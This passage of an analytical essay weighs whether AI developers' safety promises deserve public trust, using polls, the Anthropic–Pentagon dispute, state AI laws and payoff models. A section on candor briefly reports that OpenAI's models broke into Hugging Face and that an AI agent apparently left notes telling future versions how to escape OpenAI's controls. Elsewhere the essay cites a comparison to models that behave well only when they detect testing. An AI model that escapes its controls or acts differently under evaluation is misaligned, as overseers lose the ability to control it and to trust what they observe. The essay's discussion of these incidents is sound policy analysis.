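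Approval was also associated with trust and with willingness to use the AI again. So the strong version of the hostile media argument, that neutral answers satisfy nobody, looks wrong for most political questions. It fits the most divisive ones better. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that agreed with them. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

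Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but less than they approved of the balanced answers. Liberals liked Grok's answers more on some issues, such as abortion, and conservatives liked them more on others, such as deportation. These leans roughly canceled out in the average. A developer could therefore report an excellent average score for neutrality even if its model's answers annoyed liberals on some topics and conservatives on others.

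Neither experiment tested whether the promises themselves earn trust, because the participants didn't know who had made the model or what the company had promised. Someone who already decided that ChatGPT is liberal might judge the same balanced answer more harshly with OpenAI's name above it, much as the doctors in Kesselheim's study gave lower ratings to trials that drug companies had funded. A simple test would be to show people identical answers with and without the developer's name and pledge.

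Still, users don't have to believe a promise of neutrality to reward a developer for keeping it. They can read the chatbot's answers and keep using it if they like them. Blanket skepticism should therefore do less harm to the incentive here than it does with promises about weapons tests, which most people can judge by little besides the developer's word. It could still do some harm if skeptics never try the chatbot or dismiss each fair answer as a trick.

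### When the government is the customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the order requires chatbots to be free from political bias if their makers do business with the government. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget until November 20 to tell agencies how to buy models that meet its standards of "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

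This gives developers a reason to be neutral that doesn't depend on public trust. A developer that satisfies the agencies can sell to them even if most voters think its chatbot is biased, and a developer that doesn't satisfy them may lose those sales.

The order may have encouraged developers to publish evidence. OpenAI released its evaluation in October, when it still wasn't clear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Anthropic released its own a week before the guidance was due, and Fortune linked the announcement to the administration's campaign. But the order can't be the only reason, because Anthropic had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024 and reporting tests for political bias since February 2025.

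The main objection is that a government may prefer a chatbot that agrees with it. Axios points out that the order's definition of bias refers to the government's position on contentious issues, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. Anthropic promises that Claude will make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. A model that did this for DEI would keep that promise, but an official who took the order's definition literally might mark it down. The next administration could want the opposite answer. Hall complains in *AI's Political Architecture* that the mandate came without a definition of ideological bias, a way to measure it, or guidance on how to keep the mandate from turning into censorship.

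If agencies reward agreement, a developer that breaks its promise of neutrality by favoring the administration's views gets the contract. Its other customers may notice and start to suspect that even its balanced answers are meant to please the president. Agencies could reduce this risk by having people on both sides of each issue rate the answers, as Stray and colleagues did, and buying only models that both sides rate well. A model that repeated the administration's views would probably fail, since one-sided answers in their study scored below 0.5 with people who held the opposing view.

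## Who rewards or punishes an AI developer for its promises?

Most safety promises are harder for the public to check than a chatbot's political answers. The harm that public disbelief does to those promises depends on how much the developer stood to gain from public belief. In the payoff condition, V is the value of getting credit for keeping a promise, and it comes from business customers, staff, investors and officials as well as the general public. If most of V comes from groups other than the general public, a developer can have good reasons to keep its word even if the public dismisses everything it says.

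### What the public thinks

YouGov (2026) reported in February that 58 percent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, while 35 percent trusted it more than that. According to Gallup, Americans' attitudes towards AI had improved for two years before they worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. But these surveys asked about the technology, and someone can doubt a chatbot's answers without having any opinion about its developer's promises.

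Distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI either. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes Americans as souring on AI even as they find more reasons to use it. According to the website mythos.one's summary of the figures, AI ranks tenth in distrust out of 198 categories, near tobacco, dating apps and crypto. Those industries also have many customers. Morning Consult considers distrust a growing threat to AI companies, and it may be right in the long run, but so far developers don't seem to lose many users over it.

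Many people also can't tell the developers apart. In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked whether people had strong feelings about any of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to distinguish them. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 American adults, 90 percent had heard of ChatGPT and 83 percent had heard of Google's Gemini, but only 51 percent had heard of Anthropic's Claude.

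Someone who has never heard of Claude can't reward Anthropic for a careful safety policy. This lack of information affects Anthropic in much the same way as blanket skepticism, but it is easier to remedy, because someone who merely lacks information may respond once they have it.

People who do know the companies distinguish between them. The Harris Poll surveyed 18,523 Americans between February 13 and March 3, 2026, and asked them to rate the reputations of companies they were familiar with. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026).

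But a reputation can change for reasons that have nothing to do with promises. OpenAI's partisan gap widened after the presidency changed parties, and it's hard to see how its record on promises would have improved its standing with Republicans relative to Democrats. Morning Consult's figures for net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) are similarly hard to connect with safety. Over a year, xAI lost 5.5 points, Meta AI 5 and OpenAI 2.2, while Anthropic gained 1.4 and Gemini gained 6. xAI and Meta have poor safety scores, but Google gained the most despite scoring below both Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps just because people liked Gemini.

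### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic kept a promise that one of its most powerful customers wanted it to drop. The best record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which covers the first of two lawsuits over it.

The US military had been using Claude under terms that had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and couldn't change or shut down a model once the military had it, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

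In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military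 contractor could do any business with the company.

Refusing the Pentagon put far more at risk than the Pentagon's own business. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, and according to Particle News, Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $14 billion. The ban on contractors was a much larger risk. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

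These were a plaintiff's estimates, and a judge blocked the restrictions on March 26, before they could take full effect. Anthropic has since said that the designation did cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic also grew extremely fast, and Particle News puts its annualized revenue at $47 billion by the time it announced its confidential filing for an initial public offering. We can't tell from total revenue whether it would have grown even faster without the dispute, or whether some customers liked what it had done.

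Consumers have shown little sign of a large reaction. Anthropic's small gain in net trust could have many causes. Its 1-point partisan gap is also weak evidence, because most of the Harris Poll's interviewing period came before Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Half the public still hadn't heard of Claude in June, so many people had no opinion to change.

Anthropic has won one lawsuit and is losing the other so far. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, and she blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that a heavily restricted model would fail during a military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the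 case on October 13. As of November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still expected a rehearing.

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. The Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other suppliers by June, according to MeriTalk, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that it planned to finish by September 30. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Anthropic kept its promise, but the military could buy from other developers.

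A blanket skeptic would probably have expected Anthropic to give in. It had three days' warning of the consequences, and in the short run it would have given up only its two limits by accepting. The refusal is therefore much stronger evidence of sincerity than a published policy, at least about those two limits. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would pause a model that all its customers wanted.

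The argument about blanket skepticism also assumes that the audience likes the promise, but in this dispute the Pentagon disliked it. V is negative for such a customer, so the customer's discernment gives the developer a reason to break its promise. With the discerning audience from the earlier example (t_K = 0.80 and t_B = 0.20) and V = −100, keeping the promise leaves the developer 60 worse off than breaking it, before counting the cost of the work itself. If officials had dismissed the limits as marketing that Anthropic would never act on, they would have had less reason to fight over them.

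### Business customers, staff and investors

The businesses that contacted Anthropic were worried about how the government might respond to their association with it. We can't infer from this worry whether they valued Anthropic's promise or believed it. A company that sells to the military may have to drop a supplier even if it admires the supplier's principles.

Businesses also have less need to trust a developer, because they can put a promise in a contract. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. A customer with those protections can sue if Anthropic breaches them. But customers mostly negotiate protection for themselves, such as continued service or data security, while a promise to prevent a biological attack mainly protects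 people who aren't party to the contract.

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, so some customers presumably choose Claude partly for its developer's reputation for safety. Sales figures can't distinguish these customers from those who just think Claude is good at programming.

Staff are probably the best judges of whether a developer keeps its promises. They can see whether a safety team gets the chips it was promised or whether a planned test takes place, so they don't have to rely on published policies. They can also resign and tell journalists why, as some members of OpenAI's Superalignment team did. If skilled researchers are hard to replace, their opinion could matter to a developer even when the public isn't paying attention.

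The Pentagon dispute gives a little evidence that staff care about these questions at companies other than their own. Thirty-eight people who worked at major AI companies submitted a brief warning the court that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI. But signing a brief is much easier than leaving a well-paid job, so this doesn't show how many people would refuse to work for a developer that broke its promises.

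Investors don't seem to have minded the dispute much. Some contacted Anthropic with concerns, but a $65 billion funding round that spring valued the company at about $965 billion. The investors in that round were buying a share of a fast-growing business, and may have invested despite its promises rather than because of them.

An investor can dislike a safety promise because they believe it. Morningstar's analyst advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. An investor who was certain Anthropic would pause for two years if a model became too dangerous might well pay less for its shares. This makes it hard for a developer to reassure both the public and investors, because anything that convinces the public that the developer will accept losses may convince investors too.

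Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, became public on October 26. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down how much it would sacrifice for safety, sound as much like a normal company as possible, and make clear that it won't slow down AI development on its own. If so, this is an example of investors rewarding weaker promises. But Anthropic had already abandoned its pause commitment in February, so the filing may just describe its existing policy.

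Investors can also worry about how officials will react to a developer. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, describes the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a risk to its share sale. Officials therefore affect a developer both through what they do and through what others expect them to do.

### Is candor punished?

A developer gets no credit for a promise or an honest admission unless people hear about it. But publicizing it can also hurt the developer, and the two courts disagree about whether that happened to Anthropic.

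Judge Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, not just for refusing its terms. Claude had come with the same two limits for about two years, during which Anthropic received security clearances and praise. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the disagreement reached the press. A Pentagon official then complained in a memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

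If she is right, Anthropic might have lost only the contract had it kept its limits quietly, but everyone else would have given it less credit. In the parallel case, the appeals court's majority rejected the retaliation claim and treated the refusal itself as a reasonable ground for the designation, so on its view staying quiet wouldn't have helped.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the attorneys general of fifteen states wrote to the company that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They demanded that it preserve eleven categories of documents. Several of the demands quote OpenAI's own public account of the incident, so its openness gave the officials material to use against it.

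OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret, however. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The attorneys general objected mainly to the break-in and to OpenAI's failure to notice it. They also cited news reports of earlier warning signs, including notes in which one AI agent apparently explained to future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's controls. OpenAI would probably have received a harsher letter if it had said nothing.

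A developer that discovered an incident nobody else knew about would find it harder to decide whether to report it. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, activists punish only companies that hide a failure, so a company that admits one avoids punishment, but state officials can punish the failure itself. To keep developers willing to report their own incidents, officials would have to treat self-reporters noticeably better than developers caught by someone else.

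The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it ran such tests safely. That condition gives OpenAI a way to satisfy them, which a blanket skeptic wouldn't offer. But developers promise in their frameworks to run these kinds of tests, and a developer that stopped for long would know less about how dangerous its models were.

Anthropic's filing shows how the law can both force a company to be candid and make it wary of candor. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. The State of AI argues that admitting to catastrophic risks there would give useful evidence to plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators, while playing the risks down creates other problems.

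Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a list of risks that Nolan says fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures a company has ever made before going public, while Mowshowitz thinks they play down the danger quite a lot. Both could be right, since Nolan is comparing the disclosures with those of ordinary companies, and Mowshowitz is comparing them with what people who worry about AI say elsewhere.

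Anthropic has also warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so this warning alone wouldn't mean much, but the Pentagon dispute makes it easier to take seriously.

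### When a promise becomes law

In the payoff condition, a legal penalty is part of S, so its effect doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the developer. An official can enforce a published safety framework by proving that the developer didn't follow it, without having trusted the developer.

Williams and Freund point out that developers' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

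SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, as the governor announced it in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

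Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how to meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. Those that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. As enacted, the Act allows the European Commission, from August 2026, to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

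The American fines are tiny for a leading developer. Morningstar's figures imply that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in July, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of 3 percent of a year's revenue at that rate would be nearly $2 billion. A developer that stood to lose billions by delaying a model wouldn't delay it just to avoid a $1 million fine, although fines for repeated violations would add up.

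A lawsuit can also hurt a company by forcing it to hand over documents, which would let other audiences judge more accurately whether it did the work it promised. Executives may be at risk too. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI under the state's general law against deceptive and unfair business practices, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to Floridians.

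In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that critics had misread an ambiguous rule, the same position it had taken in its safety report.

Before SB 53, a developer risked losing only some credibility in a dispute like this. Now a court, rather than the developer, might have to decide what the framework means. But only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the Midas Project can't take OpenAI to court under SB 53 and has to rely on the attorney general to act on its complaint.

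Watchdogs can face legal pressure. The Midas Project's founder said OpenAI had served it with a subpoena demanding its communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said a nearly identical subpoena to another group was part of its litigation with Elon Musk and aimed to uncover conflicts of interest. A small organization that has to hire lawyers has less time to check whether developers keep their promises.

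### Why a binding promise may be vaguer

A legal penalty makes breaking a promise worse for the developer, so it also makes a precise promise riskier. The expected value of announcing a promise is (1 − f)tV − fH, where f is the chance of falling short, t is the chance that the audience gives credit for a kept promise, V is the value of that credit, and H is the penalty for falling short. Suppose t is 80 percent and a developer can choose between a precise promise and a vague one. The precise promise is worth 100 in credit and has a 20 percent chance of failure. The vague one is worth 50 and has a 5 percent chance that anyone could show the developer had broken it.

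| Penalty for a broken promise | Gain from the precise promise | Gain from the vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (public criticism only) | 34 | 30.5 |
| 350 (criticism and legal action) | −6 | 20.5 |

With these invented numbers, the developer makes the precise promise when only its reputation is at stake and the vague one when it could also face legal action. The audience is equally discerning in both cases, so blanket skepticism doesn't explain the change.

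It's too early to say how strong this effect is. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why ambiguity might be useful to a developer, but not that OpenAI wrote an ambiguous rule on purpose. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks were already full of vague wording before SB 53 took effect. The American fines may also be too small to change much about how a developer writes its framework.

SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from rewriting its promises. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and explained why, and it could have done the same if the commitment had been in a framework covered by the law.

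Developers can also put their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic lists its RSP alongside a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet its statutory obligations. Separating the two could be good for safety, because the company can announce an ambitious goal without worrying that a regulator will fine it for falling short. But the incentive to meet that goal still depends on reputation. Anthropic says that missing the goals in its safety roadmap would "reflect poorly" on the company, which is true only if somebody expected it to meet them.

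Voluntary commitments aren't always clearly separate from legal expectations. Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice already expect developers to report to regulators. Publishing the reports still helps outsiders, who might otherwise never see that information. But Anthropic deserves less credit for doing the assessments behind them than it would if no law called for those assessments.

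Lawmakers could make developers' promises less vague by deciding more of the content themselves. The European code partly does this by describing in detail what a framework should contain. A regulator could also require particular tests and name who must run them. The developer would then have less room to choose an easy promise, but the rules might be out of date by the time its next model was ready.

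## What is the best case for distrusting every developer?

If a law can make developers behave, the public may not need to believe them. Some critics also think believing them does harm. They cite the size of the possible losses, developers' conflicts of interest, and the effect of promises on legislation, and they doubt that public approval could hold back a company with billions at stake.

### When mistaken trust costs more than mistaken doubt

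Suppose a developer says that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Officials can accept the claim or insist on precautions, such as having outsiders test the model before release. In this invented example, precautions always work and lead to a loss of 5, while accepting the claim leads to a loss of 100 if it is false.

| Share of developers whose claim is true | Expected loss from taking their word | Cost of precautions |
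|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 5 | 5 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 5 |

Officials should insist on precautions unless more than 95 percent of developers are honest. If the loss were 10,000, which may be more realistic for a catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 99.95 percent. Developers' record of keeping their promises falls far short of either threshold.

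But officials don't have to think badly of a developer to check on it. An official who is 90 percent sure that a developer is honest should still insist on precautions, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. In the table, a developer whose evidence raised that figure to 99 percent should be exempt from the precautions, which gives it a reason to produce the evidence, so this is an argument for strict proof. If the loss were 10,000, hardly any evidence would be good enough, and officials should take the same precautions with every developer, though they could still believe some more than others.

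Distrust also doesn't protect anyone unless it leads someone to act. If somebody uses an AI model to start an epidemic, people who never trusted the developer will get sick along with those who did.

Suppose that a trusting public takes no precautions and that 90 percent of developers are honest. Its expected loss is 10 units. A distrustful public gives developers no credit for honesty, so the honest share falls to 80 percent. Its expected loss is 20 units without precautions and 5 with them. The distrustful public is better off only if its distrust leads to precautions more than two-thirds of the time. If distrust had no effect on honesty, any chance of precautions would be an improvement.

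### A conflict of interest that every developer shares

Every leading developer makes more money if people think its models are safe, and decides most of what outsiders learn about those models. The LessWrong post against leniency, from September 2026, argues that these facts matter more than whether the people involved mean well. It gives the example of a company head who sincerely believes that their own path to very powerful AI is safer than their competitors', and who would therefore think it irresponsible not to use every available trick to win.

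According to the post, these tricks will probably be ones that a company can defend if somebody notices: leaving important items out of a report, giving an investigation a narrow scope, or choosing a convenient time to publish. The post compares developers to AI models that behave well because they can tell that someone is testing them. Outside evaluators are only a partial remedy, because they depend on the developer for access and so have reason to avoid antagonizing it.

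A developer that controls what it publishes can make good evidence nearly worthless without faking anything. Suppose a careful developer's model passes a safety test 90 percent of the time and a careless developer's model passes 30 percent of the time. If the careful developer runs one test, while the careless developer runs five independent tests and publishes only the best result, the careless developer has an 83 percent chance of having a pass to announce. An outsider who started with even odds that a developer was careful should raise that estimate to only 52 percent after hearing of a pass. If both developers had to name a single test in advance and publish the result, a pass would raise the estimate to 75 percent.

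So an outsider is right to give almost no weight to results that a developer picked, whichever developer it is. This is the best argument for treating developers alike, but it applies only to evidence that developers control, not to what Hugging Face or OpenAI insiders have revealed. Developers can also give up some of that control, and some have given up more than others. According to the LessWrong post itself, OpenAI and Anthropic are more open than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

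The post's author isn't a blanket skeptic either, because the post sets a standard of proof that a developer could meet, though a very demanding one. It lists things a developer could do to earn gentler treatment and estimates the chance that at least one leading developer will do each within a year. Essays and noncommittal statements don't count. The estimates are 20 percent for publishing an account of an incident before any outsider discovers it, 10 percent for giving up all approval rights over what external evaluators publish, and 1 percent for consistently supporting an American bill for a pause conditional on international agreement.

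The post also concedes that public pressure may make companies less transparent, especially if critics are hardest on those that disclose the most.

### Do voluntary promises get in the way of laws?

A promise can do harm even if the developer keeps it, by persuading people that they don't need a law. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) call voluntary commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of human extinction from AI. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, quoted in *Stark choices for corporate reform* (Kovvali, 2023), make a similar argument about companies' pledges to look after workers, customers and others. They think these pledges are counterproductive because they "deflect outside pressures" for government action.

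The best evidence for this comes from experiments about the environment. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand stricter rules. Malhotra (2019) describes the design:

1. Participants said how strongly they supported a strict regulation, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks.
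2. They read about something companies might do voluntarily. The promise could be deep (containers with 70 percent recycled content) or shallow (30 percent), and either all the companies in the industry or only half of them would join in.
3. They said again how strongly they supported the regulation.

Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less keen on strict regulation. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra and his colleagues also ran simulations of who would win the political fight:

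| What companies do | Cases in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 percent |
| All make a shallow promise | 16 percent |
| All make a deep promise | 4 percent |

By these figures, an industry that makes a shallow promise gets about four-fifths of the political benefit of a deep one, as long as every company joins. This is worrying because frontier safety frameworks are common among developers but mostly shallow.

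Avoiding a strict law is part of V in the payoff condition, so a developer may want credit for its promises in order to escape regulation.

Still, the public doesn't always lose when companies forestall a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that campaigning for a law is costly for the people who would benefit from it. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing enough that the extra gain from a law isn't worth campaigning for.

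For example, suppose a strict law is worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it costs 40, leaving 60. If developers voluntarily adopt safeguards worth 65, a law would add only 35, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so the public does better not to campaign. Developers avoid the law, and the public has 65 instead of 60. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which voluntary restraint makes some people better off and nobody worse off. It also reports that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups rose, which suggests that companies voluntarily do more when the threat of regulation is greater.

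The arrangement goes wrong if the public believes in safeguards that don't exist. It then doesn't campaign and ends up with nothing, whereas a blanket skeptic would have campaigned and ended up with 60. In this example, distrust leaves the public 5 worse off if the developers are honest and 60 better off if they aren't. A public that couldn't tell which was true should campaign unless it was more than 92 percent sure the developers were honest.

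That is a strong argument for blanket skepticism, but it assumes that the campaign always succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, the skeptical public can expect only 10. A public that could verify the safeguards would know when to campaign, so it would do better than either the trusting or the skeptical public.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modeled a company, activists and a regulator. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A delay of a few years might be tolerable for plastic packaging, but developers can release several generations of AI models in that time.

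However, voluntary promises sometimes become law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis for federal safety rules. Some people who favor frontier safety frameworks also don't want them to replace legislation. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that good frameworks could dramatically reduce risk but are no substitute for regulation.

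AI seems to have partly followed the aviation pattern, since several of the new laws built on developers' frameworks. Voluntary promises didn't prevent legislation, but they may have weakened or delayed it. No one can observe what legislators would have done if developers had promised nothing.

### Does distrust lead to laws or to resignation?

The participants in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments learned what companies would do and had little reason to doubt it. The results therefore show that promises weaken support for laws when people believe them, but not that disbelief strengthens it. People who think all companies lie might demand regulation, or they might conclude that nothing can be done.

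Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic waste, or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. A third group read about the same efforts and then an article accusing the industry of greenwashing. The article on retailers told readers to be wary when companies call their business environmentally friendly, and said such claims were often "a bold lie". Because the articles attacked an industry instead of one company, this experiment is closer to blanket skepticism than most research on greenwashing is.

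The accusation made people more cynical. Those who read it rated the companies' measures 0.68 points less effective on a 7-point scale than those who read the neutral text. But their support for regulation hardly changed. They were 0.16 points more supportive of making companies report on their progress than people who had read only about the voluntary efforts, a difference that could easily be chance. They were no more supportive of laws to reduce the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars.

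Support for regulation did rise among people on the political right and people less concerned about the environment, who had been less supportive to begin with. Many of the others may already have wanted strict rules, particularly on plastic. Kolcava concludes that organized petitions and campaigns are a more promising check on companies than broad shifts in public opinion.

Surveys about AI give a mixed picture of whether distrust leads to resignation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2023 survey responses from 1,099 American adults. People who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support slowing AI development, with a correlation of −0.41 between trust and support, which counts against resignation.

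Bullock and colleagues found that support for slowing AI fell by 0.27 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra trust in companies, but rose by 0.23 for each standard deviation of extra trust in government, after accounting for demographic differences and trust in AI itself. The survey can't establish that these associations are causal. If they are, someone who loses the same amount of trust in both will hardly change their mind about regulation. Distrust of companies and distrust of government also tend to go together, so a critic who wants people to demand laws should be careful not to persuade them that everyone in power is lying.

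Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulation was strong in all seven. On average, people slightly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies, although Brazilians slightly preferred company rules.

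The two surveys' results may differ because their questions did. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing development, which is controversial, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which people can easily agree with whatever they think of the companies. Neither survey measured whether distrustful people act on their distrust, such as by voting for a candidate who promises stricter rules. People can tell a pollster they want regulation and still be resigned to not getting it.

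Together, these studies give critics good reason to fear promises that people believe too easily, but little reason to expect that more distrust will bring stricter laws. In the earlier example, distrust had to lead to precautions two-thirds of the time, and nothing in these studies suggests that it does so nearly that often.

### Promises that depend on applause

A developer that would hold back a dangerous model only to protect its reputation will release it once the profits are large enough. If its leaders can rewrite its safety promise whenever they like, as Habryka complained about Anthropic's, they can change the promise instead of breaking it. On this view, people who praise such promises gain nothing and would do better to spend their time on legislation.

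Praising developers for keeping safety promises might be dangerous. A developer can earn a good reputation by keeping ten easy promises, then use it to get away with breaking a hard one. In that case, the public would have been safer if it had never trusted the company.

The problem with this argument is that the cost of keeping a promise depends partly on what the developer did earlier. Suppose being believed is worth 60 to a developer, and holding back a model costs it 10 a month. The developer will then wait up to six months in order to be believed. If it has to build its safeguards from scratch and this takes a year, it will release the model without them. But if it has already done most of the work, perhaps to keep an easier promise, it may need only two more months, and it will wait.

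Something like this happened at Anthropic, if Karnofsky is right that the RSP led to much stronger protection against jailbreaks. A critic who dismissed the whole policy because the pause would never happen would have been right about the pause but would have missed the stronger protection.

The worry about promises that are easy to keep is a good reason not to let credit for them carry over to harder ones, but it doesn't require people to ignore what developers do. Publishing test results on time shows only that a developer keeps that promise. People can give it credit for that and still expect it to release a dangerous model, and they can save most of their praise for developers that give something up.

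### What equal distrust does to the worst developer

Suppose one developer keeps 80 percent of its promises and another keeps 10 percent. If the public gives both 5 percent credence, it underrates the careful developer by 75 points and the careless one by only 5. If the public gives both the average, 45 percent, it overrates the careless developer by 35 points. Either way, the careless developer can tell customers and recruits that its competitors are no better.

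A defender of blanket skepticism can answer that laws still bind the worst developer. A rule that every developer must test its models for dangerous abilities adds little work for those that already do so and a lot for those that don't. Legislators also have good reason to write rules as if any company might be careless, because the rules will apply to future developers and executives whom they can't yet judge.

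This is a good argument for uniform rules, and people who trust some developers more than others can accept it. It also partly answers the objection that developers won't produce evidence for an audience that ignores it, since a law can require them to.

But somebody then has to read the evidence and treat developers differently because of it. A regulator that assumed every test report was worthless would have no grounds for approving one model and blocking another. Ordinary people could reasonably dismiss everything developers say about themselves and leave the judging to a regulator that does read the evidence, if they had one they trusted more than the developers.

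## How can critics tell kept promises from broken ones?

No regulator thoroughly checks yet whether AI developers keep their safety promises, so much of this work falls to critics. Adam Zerner once suggested a "wall of shame", a website listing the safety promises that developers had broken, to give them more reason not to back out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch and was already tracking promises, worried that it would discourage developers from promising anything that outsiders could check. He also thought that a company that makes real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none.

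Zerner then proposed a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing companies should do. A cell would be black if the company never promised to do it, orange if it promised, and green if it does it. Stein-Perlman called this progress, but he thought nearly all the promises were too weak or vague for compliance to matter much, since a company can comply with a weak policy and still be unsafe. He preferred to track how well a company is doing on safety.

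### Scoring what developers do

Suppose there are five precautions that every developer should take. Developer A promises all five and takes four. Developer B promises nothing and takes one. Developer C promises all five and takes none. Here are three ways to score them:

| Scoring method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promises (fewer is better) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Two points for a precaution taken, one for a promise not kept | 9 | 2 | 5 |
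| Precautions taken | 4 | 1 | 0 |

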